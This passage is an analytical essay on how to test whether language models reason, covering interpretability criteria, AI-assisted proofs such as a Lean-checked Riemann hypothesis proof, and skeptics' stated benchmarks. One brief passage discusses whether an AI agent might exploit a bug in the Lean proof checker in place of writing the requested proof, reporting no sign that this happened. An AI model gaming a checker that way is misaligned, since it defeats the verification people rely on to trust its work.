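These experiments suggest four requirements that a skeptic and a proponent could both set for an intermediate result. The table lists each requirement, a way to test it, and the objection a skeptic could still raise if the result passes.

| The intermediate result is... | Test | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| represented | A probe reads it correctly on problems that the probe wasn't trained on | The model may not use it |
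| causally used | Replacing it changes the answer to the one that follows from the replacement | This may work only for familiar facts |
| reused | The same replacement has the right effect on different subjects and tasks | The tasks may all resemble the training data |
| predictive of errors | A tester who sees only the inside of the network forecasts which problems it will get wrong, and ideally how | The forecast may rely on general signs of confidence |

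Skeptics and proponents would need to set thresholds and comparison groups for each. For causal use, they could agree on the share of replacements that must produce the predicted answer, and compare the measured share with the share when the same activations are inserted in a random place. They would also have to choose the problems beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped their features before measuring the effects of changing them, which is good practice, but they picked their examples because the method had revealed something interesting.

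The fourth criterion has had the least attention in these studies. Yang and colleagues, for instance, ran their patching experiment on 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. An account of how a model reaches correct answers is more convincing if it also predicts when the model will make mistakes.

A contest announced in July 2026 makes such predictions its main task (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*). Each entrant receives a difficult mathematics problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of alteration, such as new numbers. The entrant's program can examine the model's internals and must predict whether the model would still succeed on the altered versions. The organizers determine the right answers by generating those versions and running the model on them. Entries are scored on their accuracy on 30 unpublished problems, and guessing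 would score about 50%.

In the organizers' own trials on one small reasoning model, a simple probe scored 58%, give or take about 7.5 points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. A method based on the model's confidence while it wrote its chain of thought scored 69%, give or take about 10 points. That is better, but low confidence can predict failure without revealing how the model reasons. A winning program would be good evidence that robust and brittle solutions differ inside the network. To show that the difference involves reasoning, it would also have to identify the intermediate steps.

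### Whether anyone named a mechanism beforehand

Block's and Pavlick's arguments give skeptics a reason to want evidence from inside the network. But asking for a mechanism sets a criterion only if the person asking specifies which mechanism would be enough.

Marcus came closer in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, which Yang and colleagues cite for the hypothesis that human-like abstraction requires innate machinery for processing symbols. They count their result as evidence against the need for innateness, since Llama acquired such machinery in training. They also suggest that it vindicates those who, like the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, said the mind needs some kind of symbol processing. Both readings are reasonable, but the original hypothesis combined two requirements. Skeptics who require only symbols should now grant that Llama has something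 like them for this small task. Those who also require the symbols to be innate would have to explain why a mechanism's origin affects whether it counts as reasoning.

The clearest example in these studies of criteria set in advance concerns consciousness. In 2017 Dehaene and colleagues proposed that a conscious machine would need to be able to make a piece of information available for many different uses and to monitor itself. In 2026 they judged that Claude's unspoken words met the first requirement and showed early signs of the second. They listed as missing the sudden, all-or-nothing way information seems to enter awareness in people, and proposed testing for it by showing a model images of varying contrast to see whether its internal representation switches on in the same way.

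Anthropic's researchers then added an experiment with ambiguous evidence. The early layers represented the ambiguity, while later ones settled on a single interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache accepted this as a sign of limited capacity but said it was still unclear whether the limits resembled human ones. Having information available for many uses isn't the same as reasoning with it, so none of this settles whether Claude reasons. But a process skeptic and a proponent could follow the same procedure, in which one side names a mechanism and the missing evidence, and the other looks for that evidence.

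### How much of the computation researchers can see

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model leaves gaps that nobody can interpret, and it takes the original's attention patterns as given without explaining them. Some of the tests on the original model are less independent than they look, because the way the researchers make the change guarantees part of the predicted effect. The researchers regard changes in the model's final output as the best confirmation.

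*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that most detailed studies have covered small models, narrow tasks or artificial problems. Failing to find a reasoning mechanism in a large model is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Finding one can be strong evidence of reasoning, but only for the kind of problem studied.

Two leading teams no longer have a complete account of how networks work as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025). In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team, which had mainly aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, now gives priority to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One of his reasons was a concern that models increasingly think without putting it into words, which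 makes problems harder to catch by reading what they write. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is optimistic about understanding networks in detail. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of adjustable values. If he is right, tracing may become much easier, though researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine to solve a hard problem.

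Nobody has a complete account of human reasoning at this level either. Dehaene and Naccache write that swapping one conscious thought for another "remains a dream for neuroscientists", so researchers can't yet run the Spanish experiment on a person. For now, a skeptic can't fairly require a model's mechanism to match the human one, and a proponent can't claim that it does. Both can, however, compare how people and models behave when an intermediate result changes, for example by telling a person to suppose that Dallas is in California and asking for the capital of its state.

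## Solved research problems as evidence

Researchers can trace how a small model names the capital of Texas but not yet how a large one proves a hard theorem, so for the most difficult problems, the main evidence about a model's reasoning is the solution itself.

An unsolved mathematical problem looks like an ideal test of reasoning. Nobody has found the solution, so it can't be in the training data, and a system that only repeated what it had read should almost never pass. Mathematicians can also check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

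There are two reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The training data may contain every method a proof needs, so the model may only have combined them. Companies also tend to announce the problems their models solve and not those the models fail on. If a model solves 10 problems out of 1,000, the 10 proofs are still good, but listing only those makes the model look more capable than it is. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the second concern no longer applies after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because people had spent three decades naming that problem as the one to watch. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints his remarks in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

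### From the Olympiad to October 2026

AI went from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months. The human share of the work did not shrink steadily over that period.

| Date | Result | Human share | Role of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold medal (Google DeepMind) | People wrote the problems and knew the solutions | None |
| May 2026 | Unit distance problem (OpenAI) | The model solved it in one attempt | None |
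| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI) | Disputed | A Lean proof accompanied the written one |
| October 2026 | Hundreds of results (OpenAI) | A single prompt for most of them | Varied |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Months of expert guidance | The whole proof is in Lean |

A gifted student can solve the Olympiad's problems in a few hours, so it was not a test of research. Even so, Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote in 2025 that very successful mathematicians may mention an Olympiad medal on their CVs all their lives, as Quanta Magazine notes.

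The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs, as the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Paul Erdős's conjecture about how fast the maximum number of pairs grows stood for 80 years before OpenAI's model disproved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls the disproof the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether the proof assistant Lean might have helped, he answered that people don't use Lean when they reason.

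The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. OpenAI's solution showed that the equations can break down, and it started what De Toffoli and Duede describe as a heated dispute over how much human mathematicians had contributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. A successful check of the Lean proof is therefore no evidence that the written one is correct, and a tester has to decide beforehand which of the two counts as the model's answer.

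In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706, while Torres cites a count of 377, most of them from a single prompt. One result ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behavior of prime numbers. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had spent decades on the problem, and he told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that this was "what I really tried to do".

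### How Alpöge and Claude worked

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *x*, about one number in every ln(*x*) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *n*. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) states the hypothesis for newcomers as the claim that this estimate is never off by much more than √*n*. About 279 trillion primes are below 10<sup>16</sup>, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate should miss by something like 100 million at most.

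Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as the claim that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a particular line. The zeros determine the size of this error. In August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had not proved the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. In October, OpenAI published a proof that the nontrivial zeros are at most 3/8 from the line. That limits the error to about *n*<sup>7/8</sup>, which is 100 trillion in the example, a million times what the full hypothesis allows.

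Alpöge's statement, from which Mowshowitz reprints long extracts, includes a timeline from an OpenAI announcement on October 6 to November 16. Alpöge says he was already trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a toy version of the problem, and that he then guided Claude to the right setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

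Alpöge gives one example for specialists. The proof builds on an argument by Stepanov, who settled a counterpart of the hypothesis in another number system using zeros that each occur many times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a chain of theta lifts, a construction that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. They needed to know how long the chain had to be, and Claude suggested √*X* links for a sum that runs up to *X*. Alpöge says that this should make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and that there were tens of such moments.

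By Alpöge's own account, he chose the direction and Claude supplied many of the ideas that made it work. But he works for the company that makes Claude, and he picked the example because it had impressed him.

### Checking 17.4 million lines

Alpöge released 17.4 million lines of Lean code but no paper. He first said that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, and Marcus repeated the figure. Three days later Alpöge admitted the number was a joke. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

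Nobody could have read either version in a day, but Lean doesn't require anyone to. It has a small central program, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. People still have to make sure that the kernel is checking the right thing. On November 12, eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any proof that an AI writes in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four:

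1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? The statement was already in Mathlib, the shared library of formalized mathematics, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a subtly different one? Two independent programs compared the two and found that they matched exactly.
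4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Several checkers accepted it, including independent ones written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Because Buzzard published the questions first, nobody can say that the checkers chose a standard to suit the proof.

The fourth question is whether an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Some people wondered about this because AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. Breitner, who built one of the checkers, had not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly do it, but he saw no sign of it here.

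Individual mathematicians ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the announcement that all 175,187 files compiled and that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result in a separate run a day later.

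On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. It is less than half a percent as long as Alpöge's original, most of which was unnecessary, as he had guessed.

All this shows that the theorem is true, but not how much of the proof came from Claude's reasoning, because a checker returns the same result for a proof regardless of who found it or how.

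### Guidance, generality and new ideas

Marcus objects that Alpöge, whom he calls a brilliant mathematician with brilliant instincts, drove the process, and that nobody would have needed a human guide if artificial general intelligence had arrived. This objection is about autonomy. A student who proves a lemma her supervisor suggested has still reasoned, so Claude could have reasoned even if it needed Alpöge. His guidance does make it harder to tell how much Claude did, because choosing what to try can be the hardest part of research. If Alpöge had made all the choices, Claude's share might have been routine. The √*X* suggestion counts against that, if Alpöge remembers it correctly.

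Marcus's points about Lean and Mathlib are mainly about generality. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and events since then have supported him. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which he regards as brute force that didn't generalize much. The comparison fits the skill of proving theorems better than it fits Claude, because Deep Blue's designers built it for chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that people use for many other things. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with Move 37, the surprising move with which AlphaGo unsettled the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Neither analogy is evidence, but Marcus's implies a prediction that models which can prove great theorems will remain unreliable where nothing checks their answers.

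Two days after the announcement, he also wrote that, as far as he had heard, nobody had yet drawn new techniques or concepts from the proof. This objection bears most directly on reasoning, since a proof without any new idea would be easier to explain as retrieval. The mathematician Terence Tao gave a standard for judging this in March 2026, before the result, when he said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams, who quotes him, thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains either. If number theorists find a new connection in it, they will also have to ask whether Alpöge or Claude made it.

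### Proofs that nobody has understood

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because they can in principle work through the proof themselves. A reader of Alpöge's code, however, has to trust the checking programs.

This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on whether a machine reasoned. A machine could reason in a way that nobody can follow, or produce a readable proof by copying one. Readability is also an imperfect standard for proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

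The objection may also weaken with time. Within weeks of OpenAI's result on Landau–Siegel zeros, mathematicians were posting increasingly simple versions. Ben Green of Oxford worked out an elegant one in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, got it down to three pages. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales told Quanta Magazine that instead of reading AI papers directly, he generally asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks again when he gets stuck.

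The Riemann proof is at an earlier stage. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems, still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses. The number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk about the proof at Cambridge, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the lecture theater was packed.

### Parrots with a proof checker

"Stochastic parrot" is a dismissive term from 2021 for a language model, based on the view that such models string words together by probability without understanding them. Aaronson used it in his title as a joke, but so many readers took it seriously that he added a note about how obvious the sarcasm was.

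His joke is about reasoning, unlike the objections about guidance or readability. Nobody had written this proof before, so the joke rebuts the view that models can only repeat their training data, but it doesn't rebut Kambhampati's view that a model can stitch together pieces of what it has absorbed until something passes a check. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that one straightforward reason for the success of AI systems is the ordinary software that guides and verifies their output.

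A model that guesses poorly can still finish a proof if a perfect checker rejects its wrong guesses. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and the model has a 1% chance of guessing each one correctly. Without a checker, it would get all 20 right once in 10<sup>40</sup> attempts. With a checker and 500 tries at each step, its chance of getting a given step is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 99.3%, and its chance of completing the proof in at most 10,000 guesses is 0.993<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%.

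But this assumes that someone has already divided the proof into the right 20 steps. Lean can confirm that a lemma is valid, but not that it helps with the Riemann hypothesis, and endless valid lemmas don't. Someone has to choose the useful ones. If Alpöge chose them, the guess-and-check explanation still holds, and Marcus's point about guidance does bear on reasoning. If Claude chose them, it was judging which intermediate results would support the conclusion, which is hard to distinguish from reasoning in the ordinary sense.

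### Taking away Lean, the expert or both

The way to find out is to remove one source of help at a time and see whether the same model still succeeds.

| Condition | What success would show | Closest existing result |
|---|---|---|
| No Lean | Filtering by a checker wasn't essential | Olympiad gold |
| No expert | The model can find its own direction | Most of the October results |
| Only the problem statement | The model needed neither | The unit distance problem |

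The existing results favor the proponents. The unit distance proof is the most useful, because the model solved the problem in one attempt, without Lean to filter its guesses. Kambhampati could reply that the model had learned from automatically checked problems during training. This is probably true, but it only explains how the model acquired its ability, and students also learn from having their work marked.

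None of these results is a controlled comparison with the Riemann proof, though, because the problem, the company and the model differed as well as the help. Results also seem more reliable when a checker has verified them. Aaronson noted on November 20 that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

A controlled experiment is still possible. Future models will have the Riemann proof in their training data, but Anthropic could rerun the version of Claude that Alpöge used, without internet access. The runs could cover all four combinations of with or without Lean and with or without Alpöge's suggestions. If four complete attempts cost too much, researchers could give the model the record of the work up to just before the √*X* suggestion and count how often it makes the same suggestion. A rate of one in 1,000 would look like a lucky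 guess that somebody noticed, while a rate of one in two would be strong evidence that the idea came from Claude and not from Alpöge's selection among many guesses.

Mathematicians have also built tests from problems whose solutions they have not yet published. The best-known example is First Proof, from February 2026. As with an open problem, the solution is missing from the training data, but the testers know one exists and roughly how hard it was to find. They can also count every failure, whereas companies may announce only their successes. These problems are probably easier than famous open ones, since someone has already solved them, and each set is usable only until its solutions are published.

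### Research without a checker

Marcus's prediction about unchecked work has some support from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) describes how Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

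Poor scores on such tasks would not show that a model can't reason, since it may lack the experience in the field that is also needed to know which finding matters. Testers would also have to choose the comparison group in advance, because a model could do worse than an expert and still match a beginner.

Models may do poorly at research because they can't tell which of their drafts are good. Researchers could test this explanation by giving them a reviewer who only accepts or rejects each draft. If scores rose sharply, the models could already produce good research but couldn't recognize it. If scores barely rose, the problem would be the ideas themselves.

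## Criteria that each side stated on its own

If a model did good research with nothing to check its answers, that would count against Marcus, because he has already said that models do worse without such checks. Since 2020, other skeptics and a few proponents have also said publicly what a machine would have to do to show reasoning or understanding. Because they said so in advance, readers can check whether they later changed their standards. Most named a task, but few said what they would conclude if a machine did it.

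### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the linguists Bender and Koller argued that no system can learn what language means from its form alone. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in place of the other. The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, its vague praise is convincing enough. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here because it can't connect words to real things.

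"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) reports tests of GPT-2, a leading language model of the time. Asked what someone chased by a bear should do with only some sticks, GPT-2 gave useless answers. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a sum that the paper argues is beyond any model trained purely on text.

That prediction was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which solved every two-digit addition problem in one test after seeing a few examples. Chatbots now also give sensible advice about using sticks to fend off a bear.

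Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its text came with other evidence of what people were talking about. Today's leading models also learn from images, human ratings and the results of running code, so their success doesn't refute the claim about learning from text alone. But GPT-3 had none of this training, and its arithmetic counts against the claim. Bender and Koller could reply that arithmetic needs no connection to the world, since numerals relate mainly to other numerals, but they chose the example themselves.

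Bender's position has hardly changed. *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?* (Downes, 2026) discusses a September interview in which she still said that people, unlike machines, attach meaning to words. Downes complains that the experts interviewed don't explain what makes the difference, and suspects they don't know how people attach meaning to words either. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Someone who holds that view has little reason to name a task that would show "AI" to be reasoning.

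### Three tasks from 2022

If someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, used this example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He believed that no text explains it, and that even a hypothetical GPT-5000 would therefore never learn it from text.

That spring Elon Musk wrote that artificial general intelligence would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet and drew up five tasks with Ernest Davis. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, list them:

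1. Watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer such questions about it, going beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a nonexpert, without just gluing together existing libraries.
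5. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A system would have to pass at least three of the tests. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other supporters raised the total to $500,000. Ben Goertzel, who has long worked toward general AI, agreed that the tests would show real progress. Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

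Hofstadter published his test in The Economist in June 2022. He and a friend had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. Its answers included a world record of 18 hours and 33 minutes for walking across the English Channel, and October 2016 as the date the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time. Hofstadter concluded that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He assumed that a system with concepts behind its words would notice that the questions were odd.

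### What skeptics ask of the evidence

Mitchell sets a standard for how to run a study and names no single task. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles, which Mitchell also published in AI Magazine in 2026. Under these principles, researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, test other explanations for a result, vary the problems, look for the mechanism, separate performance from competence, and study errors and negative results.

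Mitchell's example of testing other explanations comes from research on babies. In 2007 psychologists showed infants a puppet trying to climb a hill while a second puppet pushed it up or a third pushed it down. The infants then nearly always reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, the preference disappeared. The first team replied in 2015 that changes to the scenes might have hidden the climber's goal from the infants. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell thinks that AI research needs this kind of exchange more than it needs harder benchmarks.

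The principles favor neither side, so a proponent could accept them. But Mitchell doesn't say what score would convince her. The closest she comes is a comparison in her group's study of grid puzzles. When they solved a puzzle, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and models about 70%. A model that matched people on new puzzles would pass that part of her test.

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a scientist has to understand what a system does and can't do, and that a fake theory is worse than no theory. His group's planning experiments are based on a more specific criterion, that a system that has learned to plan should still be able to do so when someone disguises the vocabulary. GPT-4 originally solved 35.6% of ordinary block-stacking problems and at most 2% of disguised ones. Corrêa and colleagues have since found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solves almost as many problems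 when random strings replace the ordinary names.

In July 2026, Kambhampati said that most of the time newer models probably still don't learn the algorithm a task calls for. This fits his earlier view, but tests with disguised words no longer give it much support. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google told the magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Both sides could test for this if it had a pass mark.

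Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) argue in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* that a test of advanced reasoning must rule out both memory and prompt-guided extrapolation from training data as explanations for success. They illustrate this extrapolation with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model answers 12, although 11 is by far the likelier continuation of "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text. They use this example to reject the parrot view, but they regard such extrapolation as less than advanced reasoning.

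Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues' second condition is hard to apply. They illustrate advanced reasoning with a linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language by using what she knows about other languages. Both the linguist and a model that did the same could be extrapolating from those languages. Until Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say what result would distinguish reasoning from extrapolation, they can reclassify any success as extrapolation. They also cite GPT-4's failure on disguised planning problems as evidence for their view, so the later successes should lower their confidence in it.

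### What proponents have offered

Proponents have mostly named successes that they would count as evidence of understanding. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, asked his audience to imagine a detective novel whose last page is about to name the criminal. He argued that a model has to understand the story to predict that name. In October 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, described a puzzle on the television program 60 Minutes. The rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting only the blue rooms, and Hinton took this as evidence of understanding.

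In these statements, neither Sutskever nor Hinton said what failure would count against his claim, but each claim suggests a test. To test Sutskever's, researchers could use unpublished detective novels and compare a model that reads the whole book with one that reads only the last chapter. If the two named the criminal equally often, correct predictions would not be evidence that the model had followed the plot. To test Hinton's, researchers could write new puzzles of the same kind, including some that need a different plan, and compare the model's score with people's. Sutskever made a substantial concession about how well models reason in November 2025, when he said that they generalize dramatically worse than people, but he didn't say how badly they would have to generalize before he would deny that they understand.

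Bubeck comes closest to making a refutable claim when he says that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem Apple reported. But he hasn't said that a collapse would make him doubt that these models reason, and he told Quanta Magazine that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do".

### The record so far

Few of these people used the words "necessary" or "sufficient", so the labels in the table are interpretations. The list could also include Chollet, who said in 2019 what a high score on ARC would show.

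| Who and when | Criterion | Necessary or sufficient | Capability or process | Status in December 2026 | Response once met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Add 3 and 5, and advise on a bear attack | Necessary | Process, judged by capability | Met | Bender still says that machines don't attach meaning to words |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Know that an object moves with a pushed table | Necessary | Capability | Met | Gave new examples involving physical skill |
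| Marcus, June 2022 | Do three of five tasks | Necessary, for general intelligence | Capability | Not shown | – |
| Hofstadter, June 2022 | Notice that a question is nonsense | Necessary | Process | Met | Largely conceded in 2023 |
| Sutskever, March 2023 | Name the criminal in a detective novel | Sufficient | Process | No agreed test | – |
| Kambhampati, 2023 | Plan as well with disguised words | Necessary | Process | Nearly met by the best models | Says that models still mostly retrieve |
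| Hinton, October 2023 | Solve the paint puzzle | Sufficient | Process | Met before he described it | – |
| Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, 2025 | Succeed where memory and extrapolation can't explain it | Necessary | Process | No agreed test | – |
| Mitchell, 2025 | Pass studies that follow six principles | Necessary | Both | No pass mark | – |
| Bubeck, July 2026 | New models avoid the collapse on Apple's puzzles | Neither (a prediction) | Capability | Open | – |

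### Hofstadter's concession

A year after his essay on GPT-3, Hofstadter said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected machines to eclipse people soon. In July 2023 David Brooks reported in the New York Times that Hofstadter no longer saw how anyone could deny that these systems think, if they can do what he had long regarded as the essence of thinking. After Deep Blue in 1996, he had changed his view of chess but not of machines.

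That same month, in The Atlantic, he still criticized an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice as empty and nothing like him.

Newer models usually point out that nobody can walk across the English Channel. That result didn't require Hofstadter to concede as much as he did, because noticing nonsense is at most a necessary criterion. A model could learn to flag strange questions without having concepts of bridges or countries, and developers could have trained it on the questions he published. The speed and range of progress seem to have moved him more than his own test did. That is a reasonable way to change one's mind, but others would struggle to use it as a standard because he never said how much progress would be enough.

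### LeCun's table

ChatGPT could answer LeCun's question within about a year of his interview. Its first version had learned only from text, nearly all of it written before the interview, so it probably hadn't picked up the answer from him. Either some text does contain the information, or a model can work it out from descriptions of similar things, such as cups on trays and passengers on trains. Either way, LeCun was wrong about what a model can learn from text.

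By 2024 Yann LeCun was using other examples. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and a 10-year-old can learn to load a dishwasher after being shown once, while AI systems can't. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports that he cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find easy are often the hardest for machines.

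LeCun can fairly say that the table only illustrated a broader claim, that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. But the new examples test something different. The table question was about what would happen, which a model can answer in words, whereas loading a dishwasher also takes eyes and hands. A robot that drops plates might still be able to identify where they should go. So the later examples don't replace the table question, and models' success on it should have made LeCun less sure about how much knowledge is missing from text.

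LeCun's account of reasoning suggests a better test. In the 2022 interview, he described planning as a form of reasoning in which a system imagines the results of different actions and picks the best sequence. At Brown University in April 2026, he said that choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences is a very bad method and might be dangerous. A tester could have a model predict the result of every move in an unfamiliar game before making it. Zeng and colleagues' harness already had models do something similar in the ARC games. LeCun could object that a small grid is much simpler than a kitchen, and he and a proponent could then agree on an environment of intermediate difficulty.

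### Marcus's five tasks

Marcus's list has aged better than the table example because its tasks are broader. Some of them reappeared in the bet he later signed with Miles Brundage. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus accuses LeCun of changing position without acknowledging it, and writes, "My goalposts haven't shifted". The 2022 list gives him grounds for saying so, since the tasks are public and nobody has shown a system that does three of them to the standard he set.

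The criterion of turning written proofs into code is probably the closest to being met. AI systems have produced enormous Lean proofs, but the task is to translate a given written proof. Someone would also have to compare the translation with the original, as the mismatch between OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs showed. "Arbitrary" also needs a definition, such as 100 papers drawn at random from journals.

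Most professional programmers would fail the programming task, since large programs nearly always contain bugs. A fairer threshold would allow as many bugs as a good human team leaves. The movie and novel tasks have no threshold. Models can read a whole novel and discuss its characters, but Marcus and a proponent could disagree about whether the answers are reliable, and the list does not name a judge.

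Cooking in a kitchen is the clearest example of a task that has not been met. Marcus offered it as a test of general intelligence, but it would be a poor test of reasoning, because a robot might fail only for lack of dexterity. To separate reasoning from dexterity, a model could watch through a camera and direct a person who follows its instructions literally. If dinner still went wrong, the problem would be the model's planning or its view of the kitchen.

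Some of Marcus's statements are less precise. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he recalls saying in December 2022 that ChatGPT was unreliable, hallucinated, and didn't understand the physical or psychological world. He says that scaling models up hasn't solved these problems. But he gives no error rate at which he would call a model reliable, so a model could improve a great deal without proving him wrong.

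### Do only skeptics name tests?

Skeptics often complain that they name tasks, while proponents name nothing that would refute their own view. The complaint is largely right about these statements. LeCun, Marcus, Hofstadter, and Bender and Koller all named something a machine would have to do, while Hinton and Sutskever named only things that would support their view. Musk gave a date for general intelligence but didn't accept the offer of a test.

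Logic explains some of the difference. One model that does a task refutes the claim that no language model can do it, but no single failure refutes the claim that some models sometimes reason. Proponents who make only this modest claim can't name a decisive task, but they can name a rate, such as a minimum score on new problems compared with people's. Bubeck's claim that the model reasons as a human would is stronger and should be easier to refute, because it implies that the model will find the same problems hard as people do.

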